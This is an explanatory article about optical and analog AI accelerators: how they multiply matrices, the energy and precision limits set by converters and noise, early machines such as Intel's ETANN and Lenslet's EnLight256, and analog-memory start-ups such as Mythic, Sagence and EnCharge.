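# Optical and analog AI accelerators: the companies, the foundries and the state of the technology

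## How light and analog circuits multiply matrices

Optical and analog AI accelerators are chips that do a neural network's arithmetic with light or continuously varying electrical signals instead of digital logic. They are designed for one operation, multiplying a list of numbers by a table of numbers, because it makes up most of that arithmetic. Researchers built the first such machines in the 1980s, and since the 2010s start-ups have been trying to turn the idea into products that run neural networks faster or with less energy.

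A digital processor represents a number as a pattern of bits, each a voltage that counts as either 0 or 1. An analog machine represents the number directly by the size of a physical quantity. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) gives voltages and currents as the usual choices. An optical machine can use the power of a light beam. The attraction of analog machines is that the physical behavior of their components performs the arithmetic. A single resistor or patch of darkened glass can multiply two numbers, which takes many transistors in digital logic.

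### Why neural networks are mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network passes data through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each output of the previous layer by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's weights form a table (a matrix) and its inputs form a list (a vector), so computing all the weighted sums is one matrix-vector multiplication. As Skalli and Brunner (2026) point out in *The thin line for optical neural networks towards broad practical relevance*, a layer with N inputs and N outputs needs N² multiplications but only N nonlinear steps. If N is a thousand, the layer needs a million multiplications and a thousand nonlinear steps.

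Language models follow the same pattern. Mickeler, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers*, counted the operations in GPT-2, an early language model, on a text of 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Matrix multiplications made up 99.43% of them. Softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into proportions, made up 0.56%. Yet softmax can take 22% of the running time, because graphics processors (GPUs) have far less hardware for exponentials than for multiplication. The share of operations therefore overstates how much time a faster multiplier can save. If softmax takes 22% of the time, even an infinitely fast multiplier would make the whole model less than five times faster.

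Engineers count this work in multiply-accumulates, or MACs. One MAC is one multiplication followed by one addition to a running total, and by convention it counts as two operations. Chip makers quote speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and efficiency in TOPS per watt. Dividing 2 by the energy per MAC in picojoules (trillionths of a joule, pJ) gives TOPS per watt. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a paper on analog computing in memory, gives the example of a digital multiplier that uses 0.39 pJ per MAC and so delivers 2/0.39, or 5.13, TOPS per watt.

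Published figures in these units depend on which operations and components the developers count. The same paper reduces one analog chip's published efficiency from 8,161 TOPS per watt to 127.5, because the published figure counts one-bit operations and an 8-bit multiplication contains 64 of them. Some developers count only the memory array and leave out its converters, which use a lot of power, according to *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026). For photonic chips, leaving out the lasers also raises the figure. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) lists the PACE accelerator at 2.38 TOPS per watt with its lasers and 4.21 without them.

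### One multiplication, done twice

Multiplying a matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.75) and (0.9, 0.1) by the vector (2, 4) takes four multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), one for each matrix entry. The first output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 4, and the second is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2.

The electrical version uses a grid of wires, often called a crossbar. Two horizontal wires carry the inputs, two vertical wires collect the outputs, and a resistor connects the wires at each crossing. In this example, each unit of input is 0.1 V, so inputs of 2 and 4 become 0.2 V and 0.4 V. A weight of 1 is a conductance (the inverse of resistance) of 100 microsiemens. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor is the voltage times the conductance, so each resistor multiplies an input by a weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into each vertical wire add up, which sums the products. If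 the resistors are also the memory cells that store the weights, this is called in-memory computing, and engineers have tried several kinds of cell for it.

In the optical version, one microwatt of light represents one unit of input. A splitter makes two copies of each input beam, one for each output. Each copy of the first input carries 2 microwatts, and each copy of the second carries 4. Each copy then passes through an element that transmits a fraction of the light equal to the weight. The two beams for the same output fall on one photodetector, which produces a current proportional to the total power it receives. This total equals the sum of the two beams' powers only if the beams do not interfere with each other, for example because they have different wavelengths.

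| Step | Resistor grid | Light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 × 2 | 50 µS × 0.2 V = 10 µA | 50% of 2 µW = 1 µW |
| 0.75 × 4 | 75 µS × 0.4 V = 30 µA | 75% of 4 µW = 3 µW |
| First output | 40 µA, read as 4 | 4 µW, read as 4 |
| 0.9 × 2 | 90 µS × 0.2 V = 18 µA | 90% of 2 µW = 1.8 µW |
| 0.1 × 4 | 10 µS × 0.4 V = 4 µA | 10% of 4 µW = 0.4 µW |
| Second output | 22 µA, read as 2.2 | 2.2 µW, read as 2.2 |

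All four products form at the same moment, and a bigger grid would take hardly any longer. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) built a much larger optical version on a laboratory bench. The pixels of a display supplied the inputs, the pixels of a light modulator supplied the weights, and lenses focused the products onto a detector. With 711 × 711 pixels on each device, one pass of light performed 505,521 multiplications. The team ran a small network on 130 images of handwritten digits and got about 99% right with 3.2 detected photons per multiplication. Each image took 89,400 multiplications, and the detected light for all of them totalled about 1 pJ. This is good evidence that the light itself can use very little energy, but not that the whole system can, because the figure leaves out the display, the modulator and all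 the electronics.

Neither scheme can represent a negative weight directly, since a resistor cannot have negative conductance and a beam cannot have negative brightness. *Single-Shot Optical Neural Network* (Bernstein, Sludds and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual remedies. A designer can collect the negative products on a separate wire and subtract them at the end, give each weight two detectors that push current in opposite directions, or shift all the weights up until they are positive and correct the result afterwards. Photonic chips have other options, such as interferometer meshes, which act on the light's phase as well as its brightness.

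### Converters, noise and what stays digital

Computer memory stores numbers digitally, so an accelerator has to convert them to analog signals and convert the results back. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage. In an optical machine, that voltage drives a modulator that sets the brightness of a beam. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each output current into bits. If the matrix is too large for one grid, digital adders combine the partial sums from several grids.

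These converters take up the largest share of energy and chip area in many designs. In analog memory chips, the ADCs often take up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the area, according to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025). Qin, Pong and colleagues similarly argue in *Integrated photonic computing* (2026) that converters in photonic chips use much of the energy that the optics save. Converters also limit speed. Light crosses a chip in a fraction of a nanosecond, but Skalli and Brunner object that a multiplier can only work as fast as electronic circuits feed it data.

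The translation also introduces errors. Photons arrive at random, resistors and amplifiers add electrical noise, components drift with temperature, and no two manufactured devices are exactly alike. Engineers use effective bits to measure the resolution that remains after noise and nonlinearity (*Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, 2024). By Wang and colleagues' measure, an error of 6% of the range corresponds to 4 effective bits and an error of 0.2% to about 9, with each further bit halving the error. They reached both values on the same apparatus by changing the amount of light. With two or more photons per multiplication, the error stopped falling, probably because of imperfect alignment and light leaking between neighbouring pixels. Chips are less precise than this laboratory apparatus. *LightCode* (2025), a paper on software for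 photonic processors, puts the practical limit at about 6 effective bits, or 64 distinguishable levels, and cites experiments in which networks lost up to 15% accuracy when errors were not properly handled.

Many neural networks tolerate 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, so 6 bits may be enough. More precision takes much more power in analog hardware. Once noise sets the limit, each extra bit of ADC resolution roughly quadruples the power, as *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) notes. Long sums also need many bits. If 256 cells with 32 levels each feed one wire, separating every possible total takes 13 bits. At a supply of 1 volt, an energy model in *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) gives roughly 0.9 pJ for an 8-bit conversion, 18 pJ for 12 bits and 68 pJ for 13 bits. Spread over 256 cells, a 13-bit conversion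 uses about 0.27 pJ per MAC just to read the result. Designers therefore usually read fewer bits and accept the rounding. For tasks that need errors below one part in 10,000, Skalli and Brunner consider digital encoding superior on thermodynamic grounds, whatever the device.

Most nonlinear steps also stay digital. They are difficult in optics because photons hardly interact with one another. In MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*, Saumil Bandyopadhyay explains that forcing light to behave nonlinearly takes a lot of power. He led the work on a chip that performs these steps by diverting a little of the light to photodiodes and using the resulting current to control the rest. The chip ran a small classifier in under half a nanosecond with more than 92% accuracy.

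Mickeler and colleagues replaced softmax with the natural response curve of an optical modulator. In simulation, GPT-2 learned almost as well as with the real function (a test loss of 3.522 against 3.513, where lower is better). However, the model broke down once noise passed about 1% of the signal range, and the modulators' noise was nearly 10% at their full speed of 10 billion symbols per second. Until someone closes that gap, it is safer to compute softmax in a digital circuit.

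Most designs, and practically all optical ones, keep the weights in ordinary digital memory and load them into the multiplier a block at a time, because large models have so many weights. A language model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Holding all the weights in analog form would take about 17 million grids of 64 × 64 cells.

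### The energy of one multiply-accumulate

How much all this conversion costs depends on how often the chip can use each converted number. Suppose a chip holds an N × N matrix and applies it to B different vectors before loading the next matrix. It performs N² × B MACs. For each vector it converts N inputs and N outputs, and for the whole batch it loads N² weights. Dividing the total energy by the number of MACs gives

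E per MAC = E_analog + (E_in + E_out)/N + E_weight/B

where E_analog is the energy of the multiplication itself (laser light or current through the resistors), E_in and E_out are the energies of one input and one output conversion, and E_weight is the energy of setting one weight. Bernstein and colleagues do their accounts in the same way, except that their weights stay put and the last term drops out.

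If every conversion takes 1 pJ, including the one that sets a weight, and E_analog is ignored, then with N = 64 the inputs and outputs contribute 2/64, or about 0.03 pJ. When B is very large, that is the whole conversion energy. When B = 1, each weight takes another 1 pJ to load and is used only once, so the total rises to about 1.03 pJ.

| Conversion energy per MAC | B = 1 | B = 32 | B very large |
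| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 64 | 1.03 pJ | 0.06 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
| N = 1,024 | 1.00 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 0.002 pJ |

For comparison, Bernstein and colleagues put digital accelerators at roughly 0.1 to 1 pJ per MAC including memory access, and at about 0.025 pJ for the arithmetic alone. An analog chip with N = 64 can use less than 0.1 pJ per MAC if it reuses its weights heavily. If it uses each weight only once per load, it is no better than the worst digital case of about 1 pJ, and enlarging the matrix hardly helps, as the first column shows.

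The 1 pJ is a round number, and estimates differ considerably. Bernstein and colleagues assume 1 pJ for a DAC and 2 pJ for an ADC, while *LightCode* gives only 25 to 80 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per sample for a fast 8-bit pair. With the *LightCode* figures, even the B = 1 case would take less than 0.1 pJ. But the formula has so far left out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory. For an older generation of silicon, Patel and Singh quote 1,300 to 2,600 pJ to fetch 64 bits from a separate memory chip, or about 160 to 325 pJ per 8-bit weight. A digital processor uses that energy too. When each weight is used only once, memory access accounts for most of the energy, and replacing the multiplier with light or resistors changes the total little.

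Using larger matrices also reduces the energy per operation. For a proposed optical machine with N = 1,000 and fixed weights, Bernstein and colleagues estimated a total on the order of 0.01 pJ per MAC, including 0.003 pJ for the converters. They built only a slow laboratory version, which read handwritten digits with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for a digital computer running the same network. In *LightMat-HP* (2026), a more recent photonic-electronic system, efficiency rose about 32-fold as the matrices grew from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024. The gain would have been 64-fold if all of the energy per operation had fallen in proportion to 1/N.

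The matrices inside current models are thousands of units wide, far too large for present photonic chips, so the chip has to process them in tiles. Skalli and Brunner argue that the case for optical computing largely leaves out the overhead of doing this. A single grid large enough for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer would need 8,192 conversions per input vector. Split into 64 × 64 tiles, the layer becomes 4,096 small multiplications with 128 conversions each, more than half a million in total. N in the formula is therefore the size of the hardware, not the size of the model. Clever wiring can share some conversions between tiles, but achieving the saving promised for a huge matrix requires a huge multiplier.

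B depends on the task. A language model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so it uses each weight it loads for every token, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives B = 1,000. It then writes its answer one token at a time and has to go through all its weights for each, so B = 1 for a single user. Operators raise B by generating answers for many users at once (batching), though response times and memory limit how many, according to *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026). Batching doesn't raise B for attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones, because the matrices there hold each user's own conversation. B can be much higher for image recognition with a small fixed network, since the same weights can be used for millions of pictures.

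One solution is to leave the weights in the analog cells permanently, but companies disagree about it. In a Semiconductor Engineering article on the revival of analog in-memory computing, the start-up Sagence describes chips with hundreds of millions of flash cells that permanently hold whole models. Naveen Verma, who heads its rival EnCharge AI, rejects this approach. Some weights are used far more often than others, he argues, so cells tied to a single weight would often sit idle. EnCharge reloads its cells, which it builds from the fast memory used in ordinary processors. Flash would be a poor choice for this because writing to it takes about a thousand times longer. Both positions are consistent with the formula, since Sagence removes the last term by using a great deal of silicon, while EnCharge needs a large B.

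### Computing with light and carrying data by light

Much of the photonics in AI data centres is optical interconnect, which carries data between chips or servers without computing anything. A modulator encodes bits on a laser beam, a fibre or a channel on the chip guides the light, and a detector at the far end recovers the same bits. In optical computing, the light that arrives encodes a result calculated from the inputs, such as the weighted sums in the table above.

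Optical communication and optical computing share much of their hardware but place very different demands on it. Mickeler and colleagues computed with the curved part of the response curve of a type of modulator that engineers normally operate in the nearly straight part for communication. In the simplest link, the receiver only has to decide whether a pulse means 0 or 1, so it can tolerate moderate noise, and error correction can fix occasional mistakes. In an analog computation, any noise directly affects the answer. A link also doesn't need a large matrix or reused weights to be worthwhile. It competes with copper wire over distances where copper loses much of the signal. Skalli and Brunner observe that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, have so far limited their photonic plans to communication.

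### From a design to a working chip

Almost every company in this field designs its own chips and pays a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, to produce them. The foundry supplies a process design kit, a library of components it has tested (for a photonic chip, light channels, modulators and detectors) and the rules for combining them. When the design is finished, the company sends the files to the foundry, a step known as tape-out, and usually waits months to find out whether the chip works. An error generally means another round of manufacturing. Packaging then gives the bare chip its housing and connections. Photonic chips are harder to package than ordinary chips because they need a source of laser light, often delivered through optical fibres that a machine must align to within about a micrometre, and a nearby electronic chip to hold the drivers and converters. A start-up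 that uses a standard foundry process does not have to invent all its own components. Bandyopadhyay's team at MIT made its whole photonic circuit with the kind of commercial foundry processes used to make ordinary computer chips.

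## Early optical and analog processors, 1980s to 2010

Engineers built optical and electrical multipliers long before a start-up could order a photonic chip from a foundry. Some went on sale, but digital computers kept improving and took over most of the work the multipliers were meant to do.

### Lenses, masks and detectors

Optical processing started with images. A convex lens can produce an image's Fourier transform, a map of its fine and coarse patterns. In a correlator, a filter made from a reference shape sits where this map forms, and a second lens turns the filtered light back into an image with a bright point wherever the shape occurs. Anthony Vander Lugt's 1964 work on such filters helped establish the field, according to Laser Focus World's *Optical information processing awaits optoelectronic devices*. *Optical information processing* (Ozaktas and Kutay, 2021) recounts that optical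 systems of the 1960s processed radar data in quantities that digital computers could not handle.

The main customers were military. By 1991 the armed forces were using optical systems for electronic warfare and missile guidance, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computing With the Speed of Light*. A few years later a Californian firm, OCA Applied Optics, planned to sell a correlator on plug-in cards for personal computers. Laser Focus World's *Miniature optical correlator fits inside a PC* describes the prototype as about the size of two audio-cassette boxes and gives its speed as 1,000 image comparisons a second.

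A correlator can only slide one pattern across an image, whereas a vector-matrix multiplier gives every weight its own value. In *Application Of Optical Communication Technology To Optical Information Processing*, Goodman, Dias and colleagues (1980) described a multiplier that calculated Fourier transforms of electrical signals. Infrared light-emitting diodes (LEDs) supplied the input vector, the light passed through a stored matrix, and a row of photodiodes read the output. It handled 100 million data samples a second, and the team thought 10 billion was possible. The US defence report *Acousto-Optical Vector Matrix Product Processor* describes another design, which used sound waves in a crystal to modulate the light. Its projected speed was 100,000 multiplications a second by a 128 × 128 matrix of complex numbers, with 8 bits each for the real and imaginary parts, or about 1.6 billion complex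 multiplications a second.

In *Optical implementation of the Hopfield model* (1985), Farhat, Psaltis and colleagues used the same arrangement for a neural network. A Hopfield network stores patterns in its weights and, when given a damaged pattern, settles on the stored one that most resembles it. The team used 32 LEDs as neurons and a photographic transparency as the matrix, with every weight reduced to −1, 0 or +1. To allow negative weights, each row of the matrix had two strips of film and two photodiodes. Amplifiers then turned each result into a 0 or a 1 and fed it back to the LEDs.

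The network held three 32-digit words. It recovered the first even when 11 digits were wrong, and did so as well as a digital simulation. It was slow, with a response time of about 60 milliseconds, or some 17,000 multiplications a second, because the team had chosen slow electronics for convenience. The experiment tested accuracy and showed that a network could give correct answers with very crude weights.

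Ozaktas and Kutay give two main reasons why analog optics remained a specialty. Noise builds up over successive operations, which limits analog optical machines to short calculations. Digital computers don't have this problem, are easier to reprogram, and eventually became fast enough for most of the same jobs. They describe the 1980s as a time of relative stagnation, partly because researchers had moved on to digital optics and optical links. *A short history of optical computing* (Ambs, 2009) places the golden age between 1980 and 2000, but it covers optical computing as a whole.

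### Intel's ETANN, 1989

Neural networks also seemed a good match for analog electronics. *Hardware Implementations of Neural Network Models* (1989), from AT&T's Bell Labs, pointed out that they have many connections and need only moderate precision. Intel announced its own analog chip that year, the 80170 or ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network). The Computer History Museum traces the chip to a recruiting trip to Caltech in the winter of 1987–88, when Intel's Bruce McCormick discussed neural networks with the chip designer Carver Mead and returned with many ideas for building them from Intel's memory cells.

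ETANN was an early example of in-memory computing. It stored 10,240 weights as analog values in cells that keep their contents without power, and its 64 analog neurons added up the products. It could run a network with 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and 64 outputs, which takes two 64 × 64 matrices. In the early 1990s, Mark Holler, who managed Intel's neural-network products, compared it with eight other chips in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*. He listed it at 6-bit precision and 2 billion MACs a second, so one pass through all the weights took about 5 microseconds. A Bell Labs chip reached 80 billion MACs a second but accepted only one-bit inputs.

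Holler acknowledged that chips like his own ETANN had far too little memory for their processing power if they were to handle speech or vision at human speed. ETANN could use each weight about 195,000 times a second, while he estimated that a brain uses each connection about 100 times a second. He called such chips "supersonic slugs" and doubted that they would become a big business any time soon. He thought the field needed a machine with 10 million weights and half of ETANN's speed.

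Particle physicists did want microsecond answers, because they have to decide almost instantly which collisions to record. In *Investigation of a VLSI Neural Network Chip as Part of a Secondary Vertex Trigger*, Denby, Lindblad and colleagues (1993) trained an ETANN to pick out collisions that produced heavy quarks. The collisions were simulated, but the network ran on the real chip. At a strict setting, it kept 30% of the interesting events and rejected 99% of the others, a 30-fold enrichment.

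The same test revealed two problems that analog designers still face. First, the analog parts varied, so a network trained in software did not work as well on the chip, and the team had to train it for about 12,000 more steps with the chip in the loop. Even then, on a looser criterion, the chip identified 47.5% of the interesting events, against 57.0% in simulation. Second, the detector's data were digital, so the team built a board with converters, which took 4 microseconds on the way in and 5 on the way out. The conversions took longer than the chip's calculation.

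Other users tried ETANN in a missile seeker and in a synthesizer for the composer David Tudor (described in Holler's *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer*). Intel's next neural chip, the Ni1000, was entirely digital, according to Tech Monitor. Intel developed it with Nestor, and by April 1993 they had delivered it to two US military research agencies, according to Pen-Based Computing's *Nestor and Intel Show Neural Net "Recognition Accelerator"* (1993). It had 1,024 neurons and performed 20 billion integer operations a second. But specialized neural chips of every kind sold only modestly. Lindsey, in *Neural Networks in Hardware*, points to the growth of ordinary computers, which could run neural networks well enough in software.

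### Bell Labs' digital optical processor, 1990

At the start of 1990, Bell Labs demonstrated a machine from Alan Huang's team, which wanted to build a digital computer that used beams of light instead of electrical signals. The machine did not multiply matrices, so it has no matrix size or analog precision to compare. According to Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light*, IBM had already spent four years and $100 million on laser-driven switches, then largely gave up because the switches used too much energy and overheated.

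Huang's team used a switch called the S-SEED, which grew out of David Miller's work at Bell Labs. It consisted of two diodes in series that acted as a one-bit memory, and it didn't need the extremely fine adjustment that most optical switches did (*Symmetric Self-Electrooptic Effect Device*, 1989). It worked with pairs of beams and responded to which beam was brighter. The processor connected four arrays of 32 such switches in a loop (Prise, Craft and colleagues, *Optical digital processor using arrays of symmetric self-electrooptic effect devices*, 1991). It ran simple circuits, two shift registers and a decoder, at up to 1 million cycles a second, which was slower than most personal computers of the day. The switches themselves could reach 2 billion cycles a second, but this took too much laser power to drive a large array, according to the laboratory's status report, *Optical Digital Computers*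 (1990).

The demonstration machine could only count and had no permanent memory, but AT&T hoped to use the technology for speech and vision recognition, telephone switching and general computing. Later in 1990 its engineers shrank the optics onto a small quartz disc, which they intended at first for the parts of supercomputers where speed mattered most. Outsiders were doubtful. Bernard Soffer of Hughes Aircraft told Time that optical computers would have to be 10 to 100 times better than electronic ones to justify retooling. Joseph Goodman, the optical-computing pioneer at Stanford who had once taught Huang, expected the first commercial general-purpose model "between the year 2000 and infinity". Digital logic was probably the hardest job to choose for light, because it put optical switches in direct competition with transistors.

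### Lenslet's EnLight256, 2003

The Israeli start-up Lenslet, founded in 1999 with backing from Goldman Sachs and several venture funds, went back to analog multiplication. Its processor, the EnLight256, had an optical core with two digital processors around it. In the core, 256 lasers shone through a chip of 256 × 256 modulators onto 256 detectors. Lenslet's datasheet, *EnLight256* (2003), specifies 8-bit inputs and weights and one vector-matrix multiplication every 8 nanoseconds. That comes to 8 trillion MACs a second, or 16 TOPS, about a thousand times the rate of the signal processors then on sale.

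These are design figures, not measurements. The 8-bit precision applies only to the core's inputs. A full sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers can need 24 bits, so the output must have been heavily rounded. To keep the core busy, the electronics had to supply 32 gigabytes of new input every second.

Lenslet targeted mobile-phone base stations, radar, electronic warfare, video compression, security screening and genetics. Much of this work applies one fixed matrix to a long stream of signals, so the weights rarely need reloading. In October 2003 the company gave live demonstrations at a military communications exhibition in Boston, according to Light Reading's *Lenslet demos EnLight, the world's first commercial optical digital signal processor (DSP)* (2003).

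It is not clear exactly what ended EnLight. Its thousandfold lead was over the digital chips of 2003, which soon improved, and customers had to learn a special instruction set to get the full speed. EnLight did not open up a market. More than a decade later, Athale and Psaltis wrote in *Optical Computing* that optical techniques had still not found widespread acceptance in computing.

### Miller's criteria for optical logic

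David Miller had moved to Stanford by 2010, when new proposals for optical transistors were still appearing regularly. *Are optical transistors the logical next step?* (Miller, 2010) lists six requirements a device must meet to be usable in a large logic system. Miller was writing about logic, so the right-hand column below applies his list to a machine that multiplies once in light and then converts the result to electricity.

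| Requirement | For an optical logic device | For an analog multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascadability | The output has the right wavelength, beam shape and pulse shape to drive the next device | Not needed: a detector ends the optical stage, and the next one starts with fresh light |
| Fan-out | The output is strong enough to drive at least two more devices | Not needed: splitters copy the input, and the laser supplies the extra power |
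| Logic-level restoration | Each device cleans up the signal, so errors don't build up | Not needed within one multiplication, though its noise remains in the answer |
| Input/output isolation | Light reflected into the output doesn't act as an input | Less serious: reflections add some error |
| No critical biasing | The device works without a very precise operating point | Still a problem, especially for interferometers |
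| Level independent of loss | Lost light doesn't turn a 1 into a 0 | A bigger problem: any unexpected loss changes the number |

Miller judged that nearly all proposals failed most of these tests. Light beams barely affect one another, and when they do, the effect usually doesn't isolate the input from the output. A computer also passes its signals through long chains of gates, so a fault that hardly matters in one device can ruin the whole system. Miller knew of only one device that had apparently met the tests well enough for large systems, the S-SEED from Bell Labs.

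Even a device that passed would have to match a transistor's energy use. Miller estimated that a complete logic operation in silicon used about a femtojoule, and he expected this to fall to tens of attojoules, the energy of a few hundred photons. He argued that higher speed alone would not help much, because transistors could already switch in picoseconds and heat limited clock rates.

An analog multiplier has an easier target because it competes with a whole digital multiply-accumulate, which uses about 25 femtojoules for the arithmetic, and it needs no optical switch that responds to another beam. Two requirements still apply, precise settings and controlled losses. Both limit accuracy, though engineers can partly correct for them by calibration. The other requirements don't apply as long as electronics take over after each multiplication. A designer who avoids the converters by sending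 light straight through many layers has to deal with cascadability, signal strength and accumulating noise again.

Miller was much more hopeful about optical links. An electrical signal has to charge the whole wire, while an optical signal only has to deliver enough energy to charge the detector at the far end, so the energy it needs hardly depends on distance. He wrote that light competes far more easily with copper lines than with silicon devices, and called this a key outcome of the earlier research on optical logic.

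### What changed after 2010

Neural networks became valuable in the following decade. ETANN had almost no applications in 1989. The Computer History Museum attributes the later revival of neural networks to growing computer power, which made much larger networks practical. Companies such as Google and Nvidia then designed digital processors for them. The networks also gave analog machines a large market for the one operation they do well, and many could tolerate the machines' low precision better than radar and scientific computing often had.

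Meanwhile, the telecommunications industry was paying for better optical components. Network operators needed to sort and route many wavelengths of light, and advanced systems did this with arrays of light channels on semiconductor wafers (Communications of the ACM). In 2004 Intel researchers made a silicon chip that could switch light and said it would bring fibre-optic equipment down to personal-computer prices (New York Times, *Intel Says Chip Speed Breakthrough Will Alter Cyberworld*, 2004). Communications networks could use the technology much earlier than general-purpose computers because they need far fewer optical devices. Once foundries offered photonic processes to outside customers, a university group could order a chip with hundreds of components instead of aligning lenses on a table. In 2017 researchers at MIT ran part of a small neural network on such a chip.

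## Analog memory chips, 2012 to 2026

The demand for neural networks also revived the idea behind Intel's ETANN, a grid of memory cells that multiplies its inputs by the weights it stores. Mythic, the best known of the new companies, was founded in 2012 and uses flash, a close relative of ETANN's memory. Others have tried phase-change memory, resistive memory and small capacitors. By late 2026 Mythic and its rival EnCharge AI had together raised about $450 million. Mythic was still selling a chip with the same specifications as one it launched in 2021, and EnCharge had not said when its first chip would go on general sale.

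### How the cells store weights, and why they err

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra piece of conductor buried in its insulation. Electrons trapped there reduce the current at a given voltage, so the amount of trapped charge sets the weight. The charge stays when the power is off.

Commercial storage chips put three or four bits in a cell, which takes 8 or 16 levels of charge, and Semiconductor Engineering describes five-bit cells as only now emerging. An analog accelerator would ideally store 8 bits per cell, which takes 256 levels. Silicon Storage Technology, the Microchip subsidiary licensing its cells for Mythic's next chips, advertises 8-bit cells. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) also lists a read current of a few nanoamps, ten years of data retention and 100,000 rewrites. If the largest weight carries 5 nanoamps, neighbouring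 levels differ by about 0.02 nanoamps.

Storing weights at 256 levels is less demanding than storing files that way. A storage chip must identify every level exactly or it corrupts a file, while a weight that is one level off is wrong by less than half a percent of the full range. But writing 256 levels doesn't guarantee 8 effective bits in the result. Nigel Drego of Quadric, which designs digital AI processors, told Semiconductor Engineering he had not heard of any analog memory chip getting above about four effective bits.

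The start-up Sagence saves power by running its flash cells at a fraction of a nanoamp, where the transistors are almost off. In this range the current depends exponentially on the voltage, so the cells can't multiply using Ohm's law. Sagence instead stores the logarithm of each weight, because an exponential turns added logarithms into a product. On a scale from 1 to 8, the stored values for 7 and 8 are about a fifth as far apart as those for 1 and 2, so noise makes the largest weights indistinguishable first.

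Vishal Sarin, Sagence's CEO, argues that small random errors don't matter because they average out across the hundreds or thousands of cells that feed each wire. For 1,000 equal products with independent errors of 3% each, the error in the sum is only about 0.1%. However, the weights in a neural network are both positive and negative, so the products largely cancel. This makes the sum much smaller, and the error can stay near 3% of a typical result. Sagence therefore also trains networks with added noise so that they learn to tolerate it.

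Phase-change memory uses a material that can be a crystal, which conducts well, or a glass, which conducts badly. A pulse of current melts or warms part of the material, and the shape of the pulse determines how much becomes glass. The glass keeps settling long afterwards, and its conductance falls roughly as a power of time. With a typical exponent of 0.05, a cell loses about 30% of its conductance between one minute and one day after writing. A chip can compensate by scaling up its outputs, but this corrects only the average drift, because each cell drifts at its own rate.

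In 2023, IBM described two research chips that use this memory. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a chip with 35 million phase-change devices in 34 grids that delivered up to 12.4 TOPS per watt. Each weight took about three devices, so IBM needed five chips to run a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights. The accuracy was close to that of the same network in software, and it matched software on a much smaller network that recognized spoken keywords. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip* describes the other one, which held about 4 million weights and classified small photographs with 92.81% accuracy. Both chips showed that drift is manageable in networks of modest size.

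A resistive memory cell, or memristor, is a thin film of oxide between two electrodes. A voltage pulse moves atoms in the film and forms a conducting thread, which further pulses can thicken or thin. The thread is so small that the same pulse produces a slightly different conductance each time, and the current flickers as nearby defects trap and release charge. Engineers usually write a value, read it back and adjust it until it is close enough. In *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors integrated on CMOS* (2023), researchers from several universities and the start-up TetraMem used extra pulses to suppress the flicker and obtained 2,048 distinct levels, or 11 bits, from a cell. TetraMem's newest chip uses 4-bit weights, which suggests that such precision is hard to reach across the millions of cells in a product.

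EnCharge computes sums with capacitors instead of by adding currents. Its chips store weights in static memory (SRAM), the kind used in ordinary processors, with one bit in each cell. The cell multiplies its bit by the input, and the result determines whether a tiny capacitor between two metal layers above the cell is charged. The capacitors for one sum share a plate, which settles at their average voltage. If three out of four are charged, for example, it settles at three quarters of the full voltage.

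Naveen Verma, EnCharge's CEO, says the capacitors are precise because their behaviour depends only on the spacing of the wires, which factories control very well, and not on temperature. In *The 1000X Play for 2035*, Gopalakrishnan, EnCharge's chief technology officer, contrasts them with flash, phase-change and resistive cells, whose currents vary with manufacturing and noise. He claims accuracy identical to 8-bit digital arithmetic. The physical argument is sound, and designers of high-precision converters already rely on capacitors for the same reason. But an 8-bit weight takes eight SRAM cells, which are large and lose their contents when the power goes off.

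Capacitors don't remove the need for converters either, because all these grids produce an analog total that an ADC has to read. A large chip needs many ADCs. Mythic's M1076 has 79.69 million weights and 19,456 converters, according to *Feed Your Mind*, an IEEE talk on the chip. These figures are consistent with 76 grids of 1,024 × 1,024 cells with 256 converters each. Four columns would then share each converter, which saves area but takes longer because the columns have to take turns. Sarin estimates that Sagence's cells alone would use 1,000 to 10,000 times less current per operation than conventional chips, and that precise converters would reduce this advantage by a factor of ten.

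Buyers also worry about ageing. Paul Karazuba of Expedera, another designer of digital AI processors, told Semiconductor Engineering that potential customers don't know how to deal with it and that it tends to scare them away. Sagence's chips include circuits that monitor the cells for drift and reload the weights when the drift is too large.

### Getting 24 bits from 3-bit cells

In October 2025 a Peking University team published *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* in Nature Electronics. The paper describes a way to get about 24 bits of precision from resistive cells that hold only 3 bits each. Given a matrix and a result, the chip finds the vector that produces that result, which is a different task from running a neural network.

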